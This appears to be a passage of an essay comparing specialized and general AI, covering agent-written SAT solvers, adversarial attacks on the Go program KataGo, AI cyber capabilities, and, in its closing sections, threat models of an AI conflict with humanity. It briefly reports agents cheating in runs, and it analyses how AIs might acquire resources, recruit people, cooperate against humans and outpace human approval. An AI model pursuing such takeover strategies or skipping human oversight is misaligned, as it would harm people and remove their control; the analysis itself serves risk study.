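| Instruction overhead | Parameters that a task doesn't need | A model can pass the task to a program that lacks them |
| Workload | Range of tasks | People can describe a new task in plain language |
| Redesign time | Time to train or write a new specialist | It can be hours instead of years |

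The closest parallel is with instruction overhead. Suppose a company wants to sort its email into complaints and orders. A general model with 31 billion parameters may use all of them for every token it reads, even though most of what it has learned, such as chess openings and French grammar, is irrelevant to the task. A model with 31 million parameters, trained only to sort email, would need a thousandth of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's Nano-CC achieved this kind of saving in programming contests.

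The other parallels are weaker, because AI systems can learn and can write software.

### When one task helps another

Training an AI model on one task sometimes makes it better at other tasks, whereas a circuit built for one task doesn't help with others. A phone's video encoder, for example, can't speed up its modem, and each takes up its own chip area.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B. After general training on 14 million examples, the researchers made five specialists, one for each field, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. They also trained one shared model on a mix of all five fields. The table gives scores on one test per field.

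| Field | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in this field | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Coding | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Science | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using tools | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The shared model beat the maths specialist with less maths practice. If it drew problems in proportion to dataset size, it worked on about 32,000 maths problems, counting repeats, while the specialist worked on about 51,000. Some of the shared model's maths skill therefore probably came from the other fields. The coding specialist also improved at maths, from 56.0 to 61.6, although it got no maths problems in this stage.

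The shared model's lower coding score is weak evidence of interference, because the model also had less coding practice. In a clearer test from the same paper, the researchers blended the parameters of already trained specialist models without further training. Adding the coding specialist to the maths specialist raised the maths score from 77.7 to 80.3, but adding the maths specialist to the coding specialist lowered the coding score from 65.0 to 60.4. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) likewise found that maths training improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at coding.

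Results in robot research are also mixed. In *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), one model trained on several tasks and robots succeeded in 91.67% of trials, compared with 86.67% for models tuned separately for each task. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a shared model scored 0.45 on 50 simulated household tasks, while task-specialized versions scored 0.58. The specialized versions have more parameters in total, so the shared model may have had too few for 50 tasks.

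Because of transfer between tasks, a system that covers many tasks doesn't necessarily do each one worse, though the interference results show that it sometimes does. Transfer also lowers the AI equivalent of a chip's fixed design cost. Training the shared language model took 58% as much GPU time as training five specialists and combining them into one model of similar quality. The saving can be larger when examples are scarce. A company with only 200 examples of a rare type of contract can't train a language model on those alone, so it has to start from a model trained on other text.

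### New tasks from instructions

An ASIC's owner may need a new chip when the task changes, but a general model can often take on a new task from a description or a few examples. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. Engineers can then use the recorded instructions to train a second model to instruct the robot, so that it does the whole task without a human coach.

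The model also folded shirts on a type of robot it had no laundry training data for. It did about as well as expert human operators controlling that robot remotely for the first time. On tasks it had trained for, such as making espresso, it roughly matched earlier models that the company had tuned for one task each, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did.

Those specialists may have contributed to the model's performance, since its training data included recordings of earlier models at work, some of them specialized, and a version trained without such recordings did clearly worse. The new tasks mostly recombined skills the model already had, so the tests don't show that it could learn a completely unfamiliar skill from instructions.

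Like an AI system, a CPU can take on a new task without new hardware, but somebody has to write the program. A cook can give an AI-controlled robot a new task by describing it in ordinary words.

### Agents that write specialized solvers

A general AI can also build specialized tools. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Harrison Green, Claire Le Goues and Fraser Brown report an experiment from September 2026 in which AI agents wrote specialized programs for SAT, a classic logic problem.

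A SAT problem is to decide whether any choice of values for a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Engineers translate many practical problems into this form, such as checking whether two circuit designs always produce the same output or finding versions of software packages that work together. They usually then run a general SAT solver, a kind of program researchers have been improving for sixty years.

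Formulas from the same source often share a hidden structure. In one family, for example, the formulas encode whether a number of rooks can fit on a chessboard under certain rules. A general solver works through the logical clauses without using the fact that they describe a chessboard. The specialist solver that an agent wrote for this family detects the chessboard and proves by counting that there are more rooks than the rows can hold.

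The researchers used 31,809 formulas in 189 families, collected over more than 20 years of competitions. For each family, they gave 80% of the formulas to a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and kept the other 20% for the final test. Each agent had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten versions for evaluation. The agents adapted methods from the published literature to each family and invented no new algorithms.

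Each solver's score was its running time, with a penalty of twice the ten-minute limit for any formula it failed to solve. For each family, the researchers compared the specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the training formulas. General solvers' performance also varies by family, so this was a harder test than comparing the specialist with any single winner. The results depend on whether the running time includes an independent check of each answer.

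| Result | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in score | 12-fold | 5-fold |
| Families on which the specialist won | 64% | 64% |
| Families with at least a 100-fold improvement | 27% | 14% |

Checking matters because some specialized systems found answers quickly but produced proofs that took a long time to verify. In one family, including verification time turned a 917-fold advantage into a more than threefold disadvantage.

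A run cost $37 and took an hour and a half on average. The researchers ran three agents per family, each with a different proof format, and kept the best solver. The full 5-fold improvement would therefore cost about $111. A single run brought a 4.4-fold improvement on average.

The specialists could also fail badly on an unfamiliar version of their task. In one family, the final test included a formula whose variables and clauses had been renamed and reordered, a kind the agent had not seen in training. This one formula made the specialist's score about 10,000 times worse than the general solver's. Without it, the specialist's score was 14 times better than the general solver's, or twice as good with checking.

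The researchers also combined more than a hundred specialists from an early version of the project into one general solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. "SAT" here probably refers only to formulas that have a solution. The overall winner was a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 formulas according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by a German research group. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* says that AI-generated solvers compete for separate awards and can't win the regular prizes.

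Specialized solvers were probably easier to combine because 97% of them check whether a formula has the structure they expect and can reject it if it doesn't. A program can pass each formula to a solver that accepts it, which gives the user a general solver again.

### A break-even interval of two hours

By the earlier formula for tasks that keep changing, a specialist with a redesign time of 1.5 hours and a 5-fold gain needs its task to stay fixed for at least

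1.5 × 5/(5 − 1) = 1.9 hours

A specialized chip with the same 5-fold gain and a two-year redesign time needs its task to stay fixed for two and a half years to break even, about 12,000 times as long as the specialized SAT solver needs. If the SAT task changed once a day, the specialized solver would be ready for 22.5 of the 24 hours and would do 4.7 times as much work as the general solver.

A worse specialist can be worth building for a shorter task. The agents' first versions took an average of 28 minutes and $11 to produce and improved the score 1.7-fold, so they break even on time if the task lasts 68 minutes.

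These intervals assume that the computer works on the same family the whole time. For only ten formulas, a general solver is the better choice. In Green and colleagues' simulations, specialization became the best choice for most families once there were more than about 2,000 formulas, on every machine size from one core to 64. The threshold is that high partly because a large machine can solve many formulas before a specialized solver is ready. If each formula takes three minutes, a 64-core machine with a general solver finishes about 1,900 of them in an hour and a half.

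The owner can also use more than one method during the period. In the simulations, it was usually better to run the first specialist on half the cores while the agent used the other half to improve it.

The specialist was 5 times faster on average, but it was no faster than the general solver on 36% of families. No interval is long enough to justify a specialist for those families. AI can also improve general solvers. Researchers produced the winner of the 2025 competition, one of the four programs in the comparison, by using a language model to improve an existing solver.

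### Which tasks allow this

Green and colleagues give three conditions for producing specialists this way. The task must have varied workloads, so that a program can gain from specializing. It must have a measurable goal, such as speed, so that the agent can compare versions. Its answers must be easy to check, because nobody has reason to trust the agent's code.

SAT meets the last condition unusually well. Anyone can test a proposed solution by putting the values into the formula, and a small program can verify a proof that no solution exists. When the researchers ran specialists on other families' formulas, the checker caught a specialist that sometimes dropped a minus sign when reading a very long line. The researchers also audited the agents' work for cheating and had to repeat seven runs that broke the rules.

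Writing fast GPU programs is another suitable task, since a computer can time a program and compare its output with that of a slower one. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that they won a first, a second and a third prize in a contest with 245 submissions. General coding agents wrote every line of the team's entries.

Training a specialized neural network has been harder for agents. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent is given a small language model that has had only basic training and must improve the model's score on one test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own general versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a score of 32.9% for a newer agent system, up from 7.5% for the untuned models, with one GPU and ten hours per run. The developers' teams had no such limits,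 which puts the agents at a disadvantage in this comparison. But a buyer would still have done better with the general version. The specialized model has a gain below 1, so it would not be worthwhile at any level of stability.

Even a good specialist may not help the system that uses it. Green and colleagues put their specialist solvers into five real systems that rely on SAT. On new work, with checking, only two of the five became faster, and both compare circuit designs. In one of these two, the specialist rejected half of the new cases. Even without checking, the specialist for Conda, a program that installs software packages, was about 20 times slower than a newer tool that does the same job without translating it into SAT. Two of the other systems normally reuse work from one formula to the next, which the specialists could not do.

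### Specialized chips for general models

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) observed that hardware had "moved in a direction opposite to software". Chips for machine learning were becoming more specialized while researchers tried to build more general learning systems. Hwang left open whether demand would eventually favour more flexible or less flexible chips.

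The trends toward general models and specialized chips are compatible. A language model does mostly the same matrix multiplications whether a user asks for a poem or tax advice, so running a model with many uses can still be a narrow task for a chip. If a thousand companies use the same general model instead of a thousand different kinds of program, a chip designer has one large workload to consider rather than a thousand small ones, and it changes only when the model does. Taalas relied on this when it built the weights of a single language model into a chip.

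Cheap specialized programs written by AI agents may push hardware toward general-purpose chips. The agent-written SAT solvers each ran on a single CPU core and together used at least forty different methods. No one would design a chip for such a mixture, so these programs add to the demand for CPUs that AI agents already create.

### Energy, delay and reliability

A large model still uses more energy per answer than a small dedicated program. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured the energy that language models used on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. An answer to a reasoning problem took 4,625 joules on average, 25 times as much as an ordinary conversational reply, largely because the models wrote ten times as many tokens. A CPU core that draws five watts could run for about 15 minutes on 4,625 joules, longer than the ten minutes each SAT solver had per formula.

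*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that many published estimates of energy use are too high for large commercial services. Even if those estimates were cut tenfold, a large model would still use far more energy than a program that finishes in a second.

Buyers can also save energy by choosing a smaller language model. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public administration, found that energy per query varied 63-fold between models. Some small models did nearly as well as the best models with about a tenth of the energy. Other small models were among the worst in the test, so an office would have to try one on its own work before relying on it.

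Delay matters most when a machine has to react to the physical world. Most of the robots in the π0.7 tests take 50 commands a second, and the model sends commands in batches so that the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next batch. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the general model GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 published robot-control models on a set of 42 tasks but had trouble with precise and fast movements. The paper's robot system therefore uses a compact model for routine control and consults a large model when something goes wrong. Adding the large model and other tools for diagnosing and correcting failures raised the share of fully completed tasks from 40.6% to 45.4%.

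Dedicated programs are more reliable on familiar tasks because engineers can test them thoroughly in advance, but general systems are more reliable when the task changes slightly, as the example of the reordered SAT formula showed. A careful owner would keep a general solver available for such cases.

### Specialization or generality

The SAT experiment supports using specialists for repeated work. Most of them beat excellent general solvers, and their owner could keep using them without running the agent again. *Economy of Minds* (2026) found a similar advantage in a simulated market where AI agents compete for tasks. An agent added to the market that could do every part of the work multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single copy. Its instructions had become broad and vague, while the specialists had more precise rules for their own parts.

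But a general system wrote the specialist solvers in the SAT experiment. To write one of them, the agent had to recognize a chessboard in a list of logical clauses, choose an algorithm, program it and produce proofs that a checker would accept. One kind of agent did this for 189 families. Without the agent, the existing solvers would still work, but a human programmer would have to write one for each new family. If the solvers were lost, the agent could write them again for about $37 each.

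The low cost of building specialized AI systems is better evidence for general AI than for a world of separate narrow systems, at least where tasks change often. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, but one general AI could build both. The general AI would direct these systems much as a phone's CPU directs the phone's specialized units, and by Amdahl's law, its own speed would limit how much they could speed up the whole job.

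This conclusion is strongest for tasks whose answers are easy to check. An agent can find out within minutes whether its new SAT solver works. It has no test that quick for a program that gives legal advice or negotiates a contract, because a mistake may not be discovered for years. For such work, a company would have to rely on the general model's judgement, or on specialist systems that people have tested slowly in practice.

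## Whether conflict with humanity would favour general AI

A struggle for power might favour general AI even more than ordinary work does, because human opponents would react and keep creating new problems for specialised AI. A SAT formula, by contrast, stays the same while an agent writes a solver for it.

### An argument in four steps

1. A specialized system loses much of its value when its task changes.
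2. In a conflict, each side keeps changing the other's task.
3. The AI would be a generalist, and its opponents would be specialized.
4. A conflict would therefore favour the AI.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several authors defend or dispute parts of it, but the best-known case for an AI victory works differently.

The first step extends the hardware record to AI. Even the forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, which argues for specialized AI, accepts a similar point about evolution, attributing human intelligence to repeated ice ages, which favoured whichever species adapted fastest. There is evidence for the second step from computer security and board games, but applying it to a whole conflict is part of the reconstruction.

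Half of the third step comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which lists "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop: improving AI systems, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI with all of these would certainly be a generalist, but the step also assumes that its opponents would be specialists.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues for a conclusion like the fourth step, but without relying on superpowers. He estimates that if a company trained an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. The estimate assumes that training the system takes far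 more computing power than running it. In this account, the outcome depends on how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans. The AIs need roughly the range of abilities that people have, but the conflict doesn't have to reward generality.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best evidence that an opponent can change a specialist's task comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program that plays only Go, is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

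Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead made their attacker play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of each game. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could not read or change the network's weights.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. The team blocked this tactic with a simple rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Often the estimate fell only one move before the capture.

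The new attacker won 97% of its games against a KataGo that was already much stronger than the best human players. Giving KataGo more time helped only somewhat. It still lost 72% of its games when it looked so far ahead that a move would take over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker itself lost to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

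A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, copied the method without a computer's help, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues retrained it, and it then won nearly half its games.

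Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough fixes. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained against more ring attacks. They also trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, and built a new Go program with a transformer in case the fault lay in KataGo's type of network. The table shows results from both papers.

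| Defender | Attacker | Look-ahead steps per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
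| Transformer program | Retrained attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. In those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. Something similar happened in cryptocurrency, where Monero's developers changed the mining task and chip makers adapted.

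These results support the first two steps of the argument. The rules of Go stayed the same, but the attacker effectively changed KataGo's task by steering games into positions that had been rare in its training.

KataGo's defeats don't show that generalists beat specialists. The attacker was even narrower than KataGo, since it was good at little except beating KataGo and similar programs. KataGo was vulnerable because its network stayed frozen while an opponent practised against it. A general AI could have the same problem, and Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them.

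A match in July 2026 offers a closer comparison between a generalist and a specialist. Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional Go player, played three games against the Go program KataGo with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game, but *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that he won the second after almost five hours, the first official win over KataGo by any professional. He also won the third, and *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (서울신문, 2026) attributes his success to a strategy of avoiding fights and playing for territory. A person could thus steer the game towards positions that suited a human better. But three games are a small sample, and Shin needed the head start.

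### General models in computer security

Computer security is another field with opponents, and general models have done very well in it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose language model with advanced security skills. It could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws.

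Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and compares Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025, using an index that combines about fifteen security tests. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organizations may have found more flaws simply by searching more. The model found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data.

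The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the model's clearest gains in simulated attacks with many steps. Generality may help here, because an attacker has to explore a network, find and exploit a weakness, and then use what it has learned to reach the next machine. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this pace.

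Mythos Preview shows that one model can handle a wide range of tasks and still be highly skilled at attacking computers. It is weaker evidence that general systems would beat specialized ones in a conflict, because Epoch AI compared it with other AI models but not with a specialized hacking system built with the same resources. Most of the tests also used fixed targets, with no defender changing the system during the attack, so they measured skill more than the ability to adapt to an opponent.

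### Humanity as a generalist

The third step is the weakest part of the argument. Humanity as a whole is not specialized, though a radiologist or a tank may be. People learn new jobs, companies switch products, and governments move staff and money to new problems. People can also use AI, including general AI.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term AI, whose work people can judge on its own merits, from long-term AI, which pursues its own strategy for years. A program that designs a bridge is short-term AI, even if it can also write software and translate contracts. They argue that the relevant contest is between long-term AI and humans assisted by short-term AI. Their example is a company run entirely by AI competing against one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

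Barak and Edelman accept that AI may surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they expect it to have little advantage in long-term strategy, because the world is so chaotic that, beyond some point in the future, even an excellent forecaster can't do better than simple rules of thumb. As evidence that leadership depends less on intelligence than some other professions do, they cite test scores from the Swedish army. The heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, because pay depends on much besides strategic skill, and the differences between people may be small compared with those between people and a future AI.

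Their argument is a better objection to the idea of an AI with a brilliant secret plan than to the four-step argument. If nobody can plan far ahead, reacting quickly to surprises becomes more valuable.

Human decisions may also slow the human side. Suppose that each response to an attack takes five hours of work by AI and one hour for a person to approve. The human-led side then needs six hours, and an AI that approves its own plans almost instantly needs five. If both sides' AI becomes ten times as fast, the times fall to 1.5 hours and half an hour, so the human-led side goes from taking 20% longer than the AI to taking three times as long. Amdahl's law applies here too, because human approval, like the slow CPU, limits the overall speed-up.

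In computer security, people already have general AI on their side. Epoch AI reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks credits models such as Mythos Preview with doing a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stresses that people still had to direct these models and check their results. Attackers are getting similar tools. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reports that the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believe nobody can keep such capabilities from malicious users any longer.

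If both sides have general AI, generality no longer gives either an advantage. Karnofsky replies that such a balance of power would not help if the AIs shared goals that differed from people's and were willing to cooperate against humanity. Humans would then lose their general AI just when they needed it. That reply is sound if its assumption holds, but it makes the outcome depend much more on whose side the AIs took than on whether conflict rewards generality.

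### The stable parts of a conflict

An opponent can change some tasks in hours and others hardly at all. The table gives a rough division.

| Part of the conflict | What an opponent can change quickly | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending software | Which flaws remain and which attacks work | Skill and fast adaptation |
| Persuading and deceiving people | What people have heard and whom they trust | Skill and fast adaptation |
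| Generating electricity | Little, short of damaging the equipment | Existing power stations and grids |
| Making chips, vehicles and weapons | Which designs are useful | Existing factories and materials |
| Moving fuel and supplies | Which routes are safe | Existing vehicles, roads and stores |
| Guarding buildings | Where and how an attack comes | Walls, distance and enough guards |

A data centre needs much the same power supply whatever strategy its owner follows, so specialized equipment keeps its value. Physical equipment, such as new grid connections and newly designed chips, also takes a long time to build, and an AI that invents a better weapon in an hour still needs a factory to make it.

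Humans own nearly all of this stock today. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs would therefore have to acquire servers, property and eventually robots that can build military equipment. They might earn the money or recruit people to help them. Karnofsky also expects companies to put AIs in charge of many robots and weapons because it is profitable. The more of this equipment AIs control when a conflict begins, the less owning it would help humans.

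Barak and Edelman are less worried about recruitment. They doubt that greater intelligence helps much in persuading others, and give the example of a person trying to talk a dog out of its bone. But a dog doesn't understand offers of money, which many people accept.

Better defences can also make a changing task more stable. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could write far more software that is mathematically proven to behave as intended. If the proof rules out a certain kind of attack, that attack fails however quickly the opponent adapts. The opponent could still look for something the proof doesn't cover, such as a faulty chip or an employee who can be bribed.

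### A thousand narrow systems against one general AI

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* challenges the idea that general AI would win a conflict. Its bet is that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform a single general AI at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. The post argues that a general AI needs more training and testing, and takes longer to produce each answer because its network is enormous.

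Betting on special-purpose AI is reasonable when people can divide an objective into stable parts. Small, fast networks could each handle one part, such as analysing satellite images, planning deliveries or detecting engine faults.

But someone has to divide the objective, pass results between the networks, and decide what to do when the enemy does something none of them covers. If people do this, human generalists are in charge of the narrow side, and if an AI does it, the narrow side includes a general AI. The bet also limits the general AI to one copy, although its owner could run many copies or use it to build narrow systems, as the agents in the SAT experiment did.

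The same post argues that narrow networks are safe because their weights don't change after training, so they can't remember which steps of a plan they have completed. Today's AI agents show that this is wrong, because an agent with fixed weights can keep a written record of its work and read it before each new step.

Another objection is that an AI trained for ordinary work would be bad at taking over the world. Training removes the faults that matter for a system's job and leaves others in place. The Go program KataGo, for example, kept a serious weakness for years because ring-shaped groups of stones were rare in its practice games.

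The usual reply is that a takeover would require many of the same skills as ordinary work. Companies want AI that can plan, find security flaws, manage projects and negotiate, and general models have often improved at many of these tasks together. Sceptics answer that an AI would have to outdo other AIs as well as people, and that a single system is unlikely to be the best at everything. Their argument is strongest if the other AIs stay on the side of humans.

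Lack of practice seems a more serious problem for the AI. The ring attacker trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one GPU, always against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. An AI can practise breaking into a copy of a program in the same way, but it can't replay a war against humanity thousands of times, and a failed first attempt would warn its opponents.

### Breadth, speed of adaptation and skill

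In the four-step argument, a "generalist" is someone who can do many tasks, adapts quickly and performs well. But these are separate qualities, as they are in chips, and the contestants in this section combine them differently.

| Contestant | Breadth | Speed of adaptation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Only Go | None during a match | Far above human in ordinary Go |
| Ring attacker | Beating KataGo and similar programs | Another 1,155 GPU-days of training after the first repair | Below human amateurs in ordinary Go |
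| Shin Jin-seo | Everything people can learn | Won the two games after a loss | Below KataGo in ordinary Go |
| Mythos Preview | Many kinds of computer work | Largely unmeasured in the security tests | Comparable to elite security researchers, according to Mozilla |

Breadth helps in a conflict mainly when it makes a side faster or better at the tasks that arise. An AI that knows a little about everything could lose to a narrow system that its owners update every day.

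Resources matter too, and a side that adapts more slowly can win if it has enough of them. Suppose humans have 100 units of equipment and an AI has 20. Each side changes the other's task at regular intervals, which makes all of the other's equipment useless until it adapts. Humans need 10 days to adapt and the AI needs one. If R is a side's equipment, L is the number of days between changes and d is the number of days it needs to adapt, its useful work between two changes is

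R × (L − d)

as long as L is greater than d. Otherwise it is zero.

| Days between changes | Work done by humans | Work done by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 15 | 500 | 280 |
| 12 | 200 | 220 |
| 10 | 0 | 180 |

When changes come 30 days apart, the AI does less than a third as much work as the humans, even though it adapts ten times as fast. If the side that does more work wins, the AI's faster adaptation is enough for it to win only when changes come less than about 12 days apart.

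As with redesigning chips, faster adaptation helps more than extra capacity when changes are frequent. If humans kept their 100 units but halved their adaptation time to five days, they would stay ahead whenever changes came more than six days apart.

The AI could also grow. If its equipment doubled every 30 days while the humans' stayed the same, it would have 80 units in the third period and do 2,320 units of work, more than the humans' 2,000. Karnofsky's argument depends on this kind of growth, so humans could take only limited comfort from a small AI population at the start of a conflict.

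Stable tasks help the side with more equipment. Suppose half of each side's equipment does work that the opponent can't disrupt, and changes come every five days. Humans then do 250 units of work and the AI does 90, even though the other half of the humans' equipment never becomes useful. This assumes that the two halves work independently. If the humans' power stations and factories depend on software that the AI keeps disabling, all of the humans' equipment could stand idle. The outcome would then depend largely on practical details, such as whether engineers can still run a power grid by hand.
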